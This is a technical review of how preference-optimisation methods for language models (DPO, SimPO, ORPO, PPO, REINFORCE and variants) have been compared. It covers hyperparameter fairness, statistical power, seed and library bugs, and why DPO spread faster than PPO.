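Giving every method the same settings is the simplest rule, but it can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose method A scores 60% at a learning rate of 0.000001 and 50% at 0.0000003, while method B scores 50% and 60%. Both reach 60% at their better learning rate, but a test at only one rate would show a 10-point lead for whichever method that rate suits.

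Even a setting with the same name can mean different things in two methods. DPO's β multiplies a log-probability ratio summed over the whole answer. SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token and asks for a minimum margin γ:

−log σ(β[a(chosen) − a(rejected)] − γ), where a(y) = log π(y|x) / (number of tokens in y)

Suppose training raises the log-probability of each token in a 200-token preferred answer by 0.1 and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. With β = 0.1, the quantity inside DPO's σ rises by 0.1 × 200 × 0.1 = 2, while SimPO's rises by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens and SimPO averages them. Setting β to 0.1 for both methods therefore doesn't test them under equivalent conditions.

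Tuning each method separately avoids this problem but favours the method that is tuned most. Suppose a team tries 24 settings of one method and 3 of another, all 27 are equally good, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 24 runs is 1.95 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 3 is 0.85 above it, so the first method will appear 2.2 points better. Retraining the best setting of each method with new seeds would remove this false advantage.

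### Eight methods with separate searches

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight direct alignment methods, tuning each separately within roughly similar limits. In most cases they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates. For the main tests, they trained Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, then evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. They also trained the smaller Llama to summarise Reddit posts and two Qwen 2.5 models (7 and 14 billion parameters) to solve mathematics problems, which can be scored without a judge model. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

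Gorbatovski and colleagues first had to alter two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT. As published, both skip the separate SFT stage and train a base model in a single stage, with a loss that adds an imitation term to a preference term. ORPO trained this way had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0. When they ran SFT first and then used only the preference term, its win rate rose to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Extra tuning does not explain the rise, because they tried 24 combinations of settings for the published form and only three learning rates for the new one. The SFT stage alone does not explain it either, because ORPO scored 13.4% when they ran SFT first and then used the combined loss.

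The second change added a β, which neither method had. On Reddit summaries, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, and its best result was 87.2%. Someone who ran ASFT as published would have concluded that it barely worked.

These changes make the comparison of loss functions fair, but the methods tested are no longer the published ones. Part of ORPO's appeal was that it needed no SFT stage, and a developer who skips that stage still gets 14.8%.

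### Pairwise and pointwise losses

After tuning, the form of the loss separated the stronger methods from the weaker ones. Write s for the score that a method gives to an output, such as DPO's log-probability ratio multiplied by β. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, while a pointwise loss assesses each output separately. The simplest versions are:

pairwise: −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

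pointwise: −log σ(s(chosen)) − log σ(−s(rejected))

Suppose the chosen answer scores 5 and the rejected one 3. The ranking is correct, and the pairwise loss is only 0.127. The pointwise loss is 3.06, nearly all of it because the rejected answer has a positive score, so pointwise training keeps lowering that score. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a pointwise method uses some of the model's limited capacity on changes like this, which don't affect the ranking, and leaves less for pairs the model still ranks incorrectly.

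The table gives the Arena-Hard results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A setting here is one combination of β and learning rate.

| Method | Loss | Settings tried | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 19.1% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 15.2% |
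| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 15.1% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 13.5% |

All four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and only this division gives the first group so large a lead. The p-value is therefore 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can produce. It would have been the same if the two groups had been a tenth of a point apart, so it does not measure the size of the difference. Gorbatovski and colleagues got 0.014 on every measure at this size, but the measures all describe the same eight trained models, so they are not separate confirmations. The results were mixed with the 3-billion-parameter model.

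The hyperparameter search did not favour the winning pairwise methods, which had 67 settings between them, against 112 for the pointwise methods. The range of learning rates is a bigger concern, because several methods did best at one end of it. APO-Zero, Cal-DPO and NCA all did best at the lowest rate tried and might have done better at a lower one. DPO and IPO did best at the highest. On Mistral, six of the eight methods did best at the lowest rate.

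The mathematics tests provide the cleanest evidence, since the team could keep the score fixed and change only the form of the loss. ORPO and ASFT can be compared this way because both use the odds of an answer, p/(1 − p), where p is its length-adjusted probability. The other two scores come from published variants of SimPO and DPO. The figures are average accuracy over six test sets.

| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
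|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7% | 29.0% | 32.8% | 30.8% |
| AlphaPO | 29.5% | 29.2% | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| Forward KL | 26.7% | 26.4% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

The pairwise version is ahead in all six comparisons, by small amounts at 7 billion parameters and by 0.9 to 2.4 points at 14 billion. Gorbatovski and colleagues also conclude that the choice of score is secondary, but their own figures support this less well. At 14 billion parameters, replacing the odds with the forward-KL score lowers the pairwise method's result by 4.4 points, more than any change from pairwise to pointwise. Researchers already knew that the forward-KL score was weak, so the conclusion may still hold among the scores that people use.

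### Whether any method beats DPO

Gorbatovski and colleagues write that, after tuning, all the methods perform similarly to DPO or worse. In the Arena-Hard table, SimPO is ahead of DPO by 2.5 points and ORPO by 1.9. On Reddit summaries, DPO scored 91.2%. Five of the seven other methods scored higher, with APO-Zero the highest at 92.6%.

None of these leads is reliable. The summary test used 500 posts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points. SimPO's Arena-Hard lead is about 1.8 standard errors, based on published confidence intervals that leave out variation from retraining. However, SimPO led even though it was tried with only one learning rate and DPO with three. DPO had the highest average in mathematics at both model sizes, although its margin over ORPO at 14 billion parameters was 0.01 points.

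The results support the claim that no method reliably beat a tuned DPO, but not the stronger claim that no method is better. The mathematics results average over four seeds, but the seeds seem to control how the model samples its answers, not how it trains. With one training run per setting, a real advantage of one or two points would be very hard to detect.

### An equal budget for 17 algorithms

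In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave every algorithm the same amount of tuning to make the comparison fair. The team, mostly at Google, compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. For each algorithm, they chose three hyperparameters after talking to the method's inventors and tried three values of each, for 27 combinations. They did this for Reddit summaries with two kinds of reward and for a dialogue task about helpfulness and harmlessness.

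The leading methods were IPO, DPO, GRPO, best-of-n cloning (which trains the policy to imitate the best of several of its own outputs) and REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. PPO was not among them. The DPO in this study differs somewhat from the version Gorbatovski and colleagues tested, because it collected new preferences during training instead of learning from a fixed set.

Spangher and colleagues describe a coarse search, with three values per hyperparameter. The learning rates were 0.0000001, 0.000001 and 0.00001, and every best learning rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for their fixed-data methods falls within the range of the first two. Spangher and colleagues list the best settings for 15 algorithms on three tasks, and in 30 of these 45 cases the best learning rate was the lowest in the search. In nine others it was 0.0000005, which is not in the search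 they describe, so they must have tried more values than the text mentions. The list omits GRPO, although it was one of the leading algorithms.

The team withholds the details of its computing set-up "for privacy reasons" but discloses other limits. All the policies had 2 billion parameters, some reached high rewards by repeating the same output, and more work on any single algorithm might have improved its result. The judge was right only about 70% of the time, which was enough to separate a strong algorithm from a weak one but not to rank the top five, so the ranking is more useful as a shortlist.

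### Twenty losses and five seeds

Neither study trained each DPO variant enough times to measure small differences. Li (2026) tried to do this in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a single-author preprint, by training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 20 losses, including DPO, using five seeds for each. The test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level mathematics problems. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the training problems, so the experiment used no human preferences.

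DPO averaged 49.8%. Of the 19 other losses, 11 scored higher and 8 scored lower, but the only statistically significant difference was for SimPO, which scored 11.5 points below DPO. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO and that changing the loss brings negligible gains.

Li used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 19 comparisons, the threshold fell to 0.0026. If 19 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 62%. The correction is a sensible precaution, but it makes a real gain much harder to detect.

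According to Li, the design had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1 point, but the reported spreads imply that the gain would have to be much larger. DPO's standard deviation over five seeds was 2.27 points. If the rival method varies as much, the standard error of the difference is 2.27 × √(2/5), or 1.44 points. With eight degrees of freedom, a difference has to reach about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points, to pass the corrected threshold. For an 80% chance of reaching it, the true gain has to be about 7.7 points.

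If the true gain is 1 point, five seeds have about a 1% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would take roughly 150 seeds per method.

The experiment provides evidence against very large gains but little evidence about moderate ones. ORPO averaged 4.1 points higher than DPO (p = 0.013), and another variant, DPOP, averaged 3.9 points higher. Either improvement would be worthwhile if real, but the test had too little statistical power to determine whether it was.

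### Seeds that changed nothing

Another problem with these spreads is that runs with different seeds were copies of each other. DPO scored exactly 51.18% with seeds 42, 123 and 456. In training on several GPUs, PyTorch's DistributedSampler sets the order of the examples using its own seed, which stays at 0 unless the programmer changes it, and Li's code did not. Because training started from pretrained weights, almost nothing else was random.

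Li noticed this after the main experiments, reported it, and retrained five methods with working seeds. The table shows four of these methods, and its last column gives the averages from the 20-loss comparison.

| Method | Score with the fault | Scores with three working seeds | Average in the 20-loss comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.5%, 52.2%, 52.0% | 52.4% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.3%, 53.2%, 48.9% | 50.5% |
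| DPO | 51.2% | 49.6%, 49.4%, 48.2% | 49.8% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 36.9%, 38.1%, 41.1% | 38.2% |

It is unclear whether the 20-loss comparison had the fault. Li writes that 12 of the 20 losses ended training with loss values identical to the last byte across all five seeds, which the fault would cause. Identical training should give identical accuracy, because the model always chose its most likely token in the test. But the reported accuracies vary for all 20 losses, with standard deviations from 0.6 to 5.1 points.

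The mismatch may exist because the accuracies come from repaired runs and the loss values from earlier ones. The averages in the last column fit this explanation, since for DPO and SimPO they are much closer to the results with working seeds than to the faulty results. However, the published compute budget covers only one set of 100 runs, and Li does not explain the mismatch. Li says the raw outputs are public, so someone could use them to settle the question. Until then, I would put little weight on any of the p-values.

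including the one for ORPO.

In the runs with working seeds, DPO's standard deviation is about 0.75 points. If that is typical, the smallest gain detectable with five seeds falls from 7.7 points to about 2.5, still well above 1 point. IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points in these runs, and its worst seed beat DPO's best. The p-value for that comparison alone is about 0.01. Three seeds are too few to justify recommending IPO, but the result casts doubt on the advice that nothing improves on DPO.

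### The setting behind SimPO's last place

Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so γ was five times β. SimPO's inventors recommend a ratio of 0.5, according to Gorbatovski and colleagues. The ratio sets how far the preferred answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected answer's before SimPO's loss gives the preference a probability above 50%. At a ratio of 0.5, the preferred answer's tokens must be on average e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely as the rejected answer's, but at a ratio of 5 they must be 148 times as likely. Hardly any pair will reach that threshold, so training gives almost equal weight to every pair, including those that the model already ranks correctly.

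Li's β of 0.1 for SimPO is also far below the best values found by tuning elsewhere. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best SimPO results with β between 0.5 and 2 on summaries and chat, and with β = 20 on mathematics with the Qwen 2.5 models. For DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, their best value was 0.1, the same as Li's. A shared β of 0.1 may therefore have suited DPO but been 200 times too small for SimPO. Li states that the variants ran with their published default settings, but this does not seem to be true for SimPO. The choice of β could easily explain the only significant result among the 20 losses.

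### Rankings that reverse with model size

With the same setting, SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters. Li presents this as a complete reversal, because at 1.5 billion parameters SimPO had been the worst of five methods and SFT the best. But the comparison uses GSM8K's strict scores, which count an answer only if it is in the requested format. The flexible scores also accept answers in other formats.

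| Method at 7 billion parameters | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

SimPO drops to fourth under the flexible rule. SFT is last under both rules, so part of the reversal remains. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal.

The 7-billion-parameter results also rest on what is in effect one run per method, because Li did not repeat the runs after repairing the seeds. These runs trained only small added layers (LoRA) at a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the rate Oh and colleagues used for LoRA on a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. Too low a learning rate may be one reason SFT improved on the untrained model by only 0.6 points. Rankings may well change with model size, but this experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of how the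 larger model was trained.

### The case for new variants

A method that is no better on average can still help in particular conditions. In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, the training task, but by only 0.5 points on MATH, which has harder problems. Someone who cares about one narrow task may therefore have good reason to compare loss functions on it. The amount of SFT data matters too. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used only 1–5% of their SFT data, DPO and IPO, which keep a reference model, did better than the other methods.

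Some recent variants change how a method uses its data. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* that the two answers' ratings differ by less than 1 point in about half of UltraFeedback's pairs. DPO can behave badly on such pairs because it only widens the gap between the answers' log-probabilities. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 5, the loss improves even though the model has become less likely to write the better answer.

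Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the clearer pairs first and then SFT to the preferred answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. In a preliminary test, they trained on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, and DPO did best with the clearest pairs, which supports the diagnosis. They also report that MixDPO beats DPO and several variants on three benchmarks. For most of the competing methods, however, they used models released by the SimPO team instead of training their own, so differences between the two teams' software and tuning may have affected the results.

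The DPO model in that comparison has a length-controlled win rate of 9.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Gorbatovski and colleagues got 23.4% from DPO with the same preference data and a slightly newer Llama of the same size. The two experiments may have used different judges and SFT data, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the 14-point gap is a reason to retune DPO before crediting the new method with an improvement.

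In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study how to generate text in one user's style, where ready-made preference pairs are rare. Their method generates several answers to a prompt, has an external evaluator score them, and picks pairs by the difference in score. At the start of training, if three answers scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, it would pair the 0.9 answer with the 0.2 answer. Later it also weights each score by how much more likely the answer has become under the current policy. They mathematically link this rule to the expected improvement from one DPO step, assuming that the gradients for different answers are nearly unrelated and about equal in size.

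Jin and colleagues report consistent gains over standard DPO variants. They choose pairs by the same score they want to raise, so the gains need to be confirmed with a different evaluator or with the users.

### Random pairs as a baseline

Any rule for choosing pairs has to beat random choice, which Oh and colleagues found surprisingly hard. Their rule takes the prompts on which the policy is least certain, then picks the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest gap in the policy's implicit DPO score. They compared training on these pairs with training on randomly chosen ones, using the same number of labels and three seeds for each.

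On the harmlessness task, selected pairs led to a higher average win rate than random pairs in six of the 12 combinations of judge and model, and a lower one in the other six. Selection looks better on the standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, where it scored higher in eight of 12 cases. The abstract's claim that selection fails to prevent the loss of general ability is therefore a little too strong, although with only three seeds, many of these differences could be due to chance.

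Selection is so slow that a fair test, giving both methods equal computing time, would let the random method run for 20 times as many cycles. If people supply the labels, three more minutes of computing per cycle may cost less than a few extra labels, in which case even a small advantage would cover the cost of selection.

This result doesn't refute Jin and colleagues, who criticise selection by implicit scores and use an external evaluator instead. But it means that a gain over another selection rule doesn't show that a method selects well, because that rule may be no better than chance.

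### Where the comparisons agree and conflict

The retests conflict most clearly on SimPO. The table shows its lead over DPO in six tests. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the first four and tuned β, while Li ran the last two without tuning it.

| Test | Model | SimPO's β | Lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5 | +0.4 points |
| Arena-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | +2.5 points |
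| Mathematics, six test sets | Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | −1.3 points |
| Mathematics, six test sets | Qwen 2.5 14B | 20 | −1.3 points |
| GSM8K, working seeds | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.1 | −10.4 points |
| GSM8K, strict scoring | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.1 | +2.0 points |

With tuning, SimPO scores within 2.5 points of DPO in either direction. The only large difference is on a small model without tuning.

The two studies overlap on GSM8K with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues found SimPO 4.0 points behind DPO, while Li found it 2.0 points ahead, but 4.0 points behind with flexible scoring. The exact match must be partly luck, since the starting models, training data and settings all differed. But the way the test treats answers in the wrong format may explain why the studies disagree about which method is better.

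The studies also disagree on which of the other methods is best. ORPO has the highest average in Li's comparison but is close to DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests. IPO is among the leaders for Spangher and colleagues but about level with DPO on Arena-Hard. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' larger models, the most consistent pattern is an advantage for pairwise losses. Li's comparison of 20 losses does not show this advantage, with pairwise methods ranking both first and last. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the advantage was also unclear in Gorbatovski and colleagues' smaller models.

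The studies agree more on how much the set-up matters. ORPO gained 9.3 points when its imitation term was moved into a separate stage, and ASFT gained 43.4 points on summaries with a suitable β. The four tuned pairwise methods scored within 2.5 points of each other on Arena-Hard. A better-tuned baseline could therefore remove a published gain of a few points over DPO, and none of these studies trained enough seeds under fair settings to show whether a gain of 1 or 2 points would remain.

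## How missing detail affects which methods are adopted

Controlled comparisons have not found either PPO or DPO to be reliably better, so measured quality alone can't explain why much open research moved from PPO to DPO in 2023 and 2024. Missing detail is one possible reason. If a paper leaves out settings that its method needs, other teams can put substantial resources into rebuilding the method and still get weak results. The method then gains a reputation for being unstable, later papers drop it as a baseline, and nobody finds out that the early reimplementations were at fault.

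If this hypothesis is right, PPO should do badly in the form people first used and well once somebody supplies the missing settings. Its use should recover after those settings become public. Lambert offers some testimony for the early steps in *Lecture 6* of his course. He recalls that when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to rebuild RLHF with open code, and most "aligned" models had been trained only with SFT. Three studies from 2024 provide harder evidence.

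### PPO before and after three settings

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why the best-known products used PPO while DPO often led the academic benchmarks. They started with PPO code based on the DeepSpeed-Chat library and added, in turn, advantage normalisation (the advantage whitening that Huang and colleagues used but did not test), larger batches, and a reference model updated slowly towards the policy. They tested each version on dialogue, scored by a reward model not used in training, and on APPS, a set of programming problems. The APPS column gives the share of introductory problems that at least one of five generated programs solved.

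| Training | Dialogue score | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| DPO | 0.611 | not run |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% |
| PPO, starting version | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% |

Iterative DPO generates new answers with the current model, labels them and trains again.

The APPS results fit the hypothesis very well. A team with the starting version would have found PPO 16 points behind iterative DPO and 21 points behind SFT without reinforcement learning. Advantage normalisation alone puts PPO ahead of iterative DPO and within half a point of SFT, and larger batches take it past both. On dialogue, however, the starting version already beat both forms of DPO, and the three additions together contributed only 0.012. Missing settings could have led people who train models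 to write code to think poorly of PPO, but this experiment gives no reason to think the same happened for dialogue, where DPO first became popular. The starting version included several standard PPO techniques, so a team working from a paper alone might have done worse.

DPO's results also depended on training details. On a safety dataset, 55.4% of its answers were safe when training began from a general SFT model. Further SFT on safe answers raised the figure to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% starting from the general SFT model. On CodeContest, a harder programming test, DPO solved no problems and produced meaningless snippets, while PPO scored 18.0%. DPO's failure may reflect a real limit of the method or a bad setting, and it is hard to tell which from one score.

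Xu and colleagues also argue mathematically that DPO's loss permits bad solutions. Suppose there are three possible outputs, the reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third 0, and the data contain one pair, in which people preferred the first to the second. The DPO loss is

log(1 + (b/a)^β),

where a and b are the policy's probabilities for the first and second outputs. The loss reaches its minimum whenever b is 0, even if a is only 0.1 and the policy gives the remaining 0.9 to the third output, which nobody has judged. PPO's KL penalty rules this out, because any probability on the third output would cost infinitely much. The example establishes what the loss allows, not how often training ends up there, and real language models don't give any output a probability of exactly 0.

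Later work has narrowed one of the differences by showing that a moving reference also helps DPO. In Yuan and colleagues' HyPO experiments, a variant with an updated reference beat ordinary DPO by 1.4 to 7.5 points of length-controlled win rate. The APPS gain also depends on model size. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO with all the recommended techniques scored 29.4% and SFT scored 30.0%, so a small laboratory could have followed all the advice and seen no benefit.

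### Removing the parts that are hard to get right

Researchers can make a method usable by simplifying it as well as by publishing the missing details. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) removed parts of PPO to see whether anything got worse. They argued that PPO's safeguards exist for agents that start from random weights, whereas a language model after SFT already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss, and training without it went at least as well.

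Their alternative is REINFORCE, which treats the whole answer as one action. It samples an answer y, gets a penalised reward R, and changes the policy in the direction

(R − b) ∇log π(y|x),

where b is a baseline reward, such as the average over training so far. RLOO ("leave one out") samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as b. If four answers earn 2, 3, 5 and 6, the last one competes with an average of 3.33 and gets a weight of +2.67, and the first competes with 4.67 and gets −2.67. Neither method needs PPO's second trained network, which predicts rewards, or the settings that come with it.

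The table gives win rates against the datasets' own reference answers, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE, average reward as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO's lead over DPO looks sound. On dialogue with Llama, its winning answers averaged 61 tokens against DPO's 104, so a judge's preference for longer answers can't explain the result. The PPO figures are more doubtful. PPO's answers in the same test averaged 16.5 tokens, hardly more than a sentence, which suggests that the training run went wrong. On Reddit summaries, Huang and colleagues' best PPO model of the same size and family beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. They used a different judge,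 so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but it is quite possible that Ahmadian and colleagues beat a weak version of PPO, which is the kind of baseline the hypothesis predicts.

Their practical conclusion has held up better than their verdict on PPO. REINFORCE was among the leaders in Spangher and colleagues' 2025 ranking and PPO was not. But some researchers still get PPO to work. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites 2025 work by Hu and colleagues in which plain PPO improved reasoning at scale, even without a KL penalty. That work used rule-based rewards, which a policy can't exploit the way it exploits a learned reward model.

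### Varying the data, the algorithm and the reward model

Both studies focus on the algorithm. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, asked how much the algorithm matters compared with the other components of training. They started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model with an average score of 56.8 on 11 benchmarks, and varied one component at a time.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the average score with DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets. With the data fixed, PPO beat DPO on all five datasets tested, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. The paper concludes that data matters most. That is probably right, but comparing 9.5 points with 0.7 exaggerates the importance of data, because the best and worst of 14 options will normally be further apart than two options are. UltraFeedback, the best dataset, scored 2.9 points higher than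 the best human-labelled one.

PPO's advantage over DPO is barely statistically significant. On the five averages alone, t is about 3.0 and the threshold is 2.78. PPO led by 2.9 points on coding but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety comes entirely from one dataset, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other.

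Better reward models improved the policies surprisingly little. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the policy with the lowest average (61.6), while the one with the lowest score (61.0) produced a policy averaging 62.2. Replacing the lowest-scoring model with a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data raised accuracy on school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average by only 0.6 points. Four reward models are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results are direct evidence that a better benchmark score does not always produce a better policy.

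Djuhera and colleagues' 2025 comparison supports the emphasis on data, although not every dataset remained as useful. HelpSteer improved Tülu 2 by 1.2 points in 2024 but the newer Llama by only 0.3. The average gap of 0.7 points between PPO and DPO matters most for adoption. A team that chose DPO in 2024 gave up that small gain and avoided a good deal of engineering, which is a reasonable trade even for someone who knows every detail of PPO.

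### Other reasons for DPO's spread

Memory use is the most obvious rival explanation. A 7-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format takes 14 gigabytes. PPO can need four such networks (the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model), or 56 gigabytes before counting the optimizer state. REINFORCE needs three, and DPO needs two. DPO also avoids the slow step of generating text during training.

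Missing detail matters more when each training run is slow or expensive. The DPO paper did not give people everything they needed, since by Lambert's account it took until about the autumn of 2023 to find the right data and settings. The models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted a wave of research. But a failed attempt at DPO takes little time. Yuan and colleagues report 7.2 hours for one DPO run, so 20 attempts would take six days. A run of OpenAI's 2019 code took almost four days, so 20 would take about 11 weeks and cost nearly $60,000. The hardware and models differ, but the example shows how an amount of guesswork that is only a nuisance with one method can be prohibitive with another.

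Public data in the right format is a weaker explanation for DPO's popularity. The pairs that train DPO can also train a reward model, and Ivison and colleagues used the same pairs for both methods. The datasets helped preference learning in general, and they helped DPO more only because it could use them without a further stage. Early library support probably mattered, but maintainers add what people ask for, so it is as much a result of DPO's popularity as a cause.

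By the end of 2024, detailed accounts of PPO and several working codebases were public. Yet Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation labels PPO "experimental", but not GRPO or RLOO. Those two methods also need sampling and share many of PPO's pitfalls with padding, end tokens and KL penalties. They differ mainly in lacking the reward predictor, and TRL supports fast text generation for both. This suggests that cost and complexity held PPO back more than missing detail did. However, a library's labels are a crude measure of use, and the same pattern would appear if PPO's bad reputation had outlasted its cause.

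### When the library defines the method

Most people who use DPO call a library function instead of implementing the formula themselves. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* groups research papers by the TRL trainer that implements their methods. In practice, the method becomes whatever that trainer computes, even where it differs from the paper.

Code for the KL penalty can follow the written formula and still produce the wrong gradient. A natural shortcut is to compute log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] for text sampled from the policy, add it to the loss and let the software differentiate it. Suppose the only possible outputs are A and B, and the policy chooses A 80% of the time while the reference model chooses it 50% of the time. Raising the policy's internal score for A changes the logarithm at a rate of 0.2 when the sample is A and −0.8 when it is B. The average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the penalty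 adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference model. The correct gradient is about 0.22. The shortcut fails because it leaves out the effect of changing the policy on which outputs are sampled.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes errors in KL gradient estimation in open projects, possibly including TRL and Open Instruct. It finds the same designs in the published pseudocode for GRPO and in later papers that borrowed it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) lists the settings that give an unbiased penalty in three libraries. In verl, users have to turn on a penalty in the reward, while in OpenRLHF they have to leave a loss option unset. Readers therefore can't tell which penalty a paper used from "KL coefficient 0.05" alone.

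Teaching material passes on the library's version of a method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches PPO through TRL code, with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and a KL target of 6. OpenAI used the same values in its 2019 and 2020 work, but here they are applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A comment beside the option `whiten_rewards` reads "Normalize advantages", which is a different operation. A reader who wants the advantage normalisation that improved PPO in Xu and colleagues' tests could instead turn on reward whitening, which led to shorter summaries and fewer wins in Huang and colleagues' tests.

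### A bug that weakened a whole set of baselines

The best-documented case of a library fault changing published conclusions comes from mathematical reasoning, not preference learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) examines recent methods that mix imitation and reinforcement learning in one stage. The papers proposing these methods reported better results than the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

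Many of the SFT baselines came from OpenRLHF, which relies on a lower-level library, DeepSpeed. When a batch is too large for memory, the program processes it in small groups and adds up their gradients. From September 2024, DeepSpeed had a bug that passed on only the first group's gradients if the user had moved the optimizer to the computer's main memory. If a batch of 64 examples were split into eight groups of eight, the model would learn from only the first eight examples.

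OpenRLHF also averaged the loss incorrectly. It took the mean for each group and then the mean of those means. If one group has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1 and another has 900 with an average loss of 2, the true average is 1.9, but this procedure gives 1.5. It counts each token in the small group nine times as heavily as each token in the large one.

Limozin and colleagues repaired the faults separately and trained three seeds of each version.

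| SFT version | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF as released | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| Optimizer repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| verl, an independent library | 53.8 |

The new methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug lowered only the baselines' scores. With correct SFT, the ordinary two-stage sequence averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, while the best published mixed method averaged 53.2. With Llama, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. One mixed method, SRFT, still led on the tests outside mathematics. The weak baseline it was compared with resulted from poor hyperparameters, not the bug.

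The fault also led researchers to underrate Llama. Earlier papers reported that Llama could not follow the full prompt, so they used a simplified one. After correct SFT, it followed the full prompt without trouble. Weak first attempts had led to a false belief that later papers copied. This fits the adoption hypothesis, except that the cause was an error in shared code rather than an omission from a paper.

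The optimizer bug could affect any program that used the same DeepSpeed options, including TRL. DPO and reward-model training with those options should have lost gradients in the same way, but the study measured only SFT, so the effect on published preference results is unknown. A second library exposed the bug by producing different results. If every team had used OpenRLHF, they would all have reproduced the wrong baseline.

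### New methods as small changes to DPO

Authors now have a strong incentive to make a method fit existing code. In the reproducibility statement for HyPO, Yuan and colleagues describe it as a "minimalist, plug-in modification" of DPO that people can add to any library that already supports DPO. DPO compares the policy's margin, which is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer, with the reference model's margin. HyPO changes one line, replacing the reference margin with 0 whenever it is negative.

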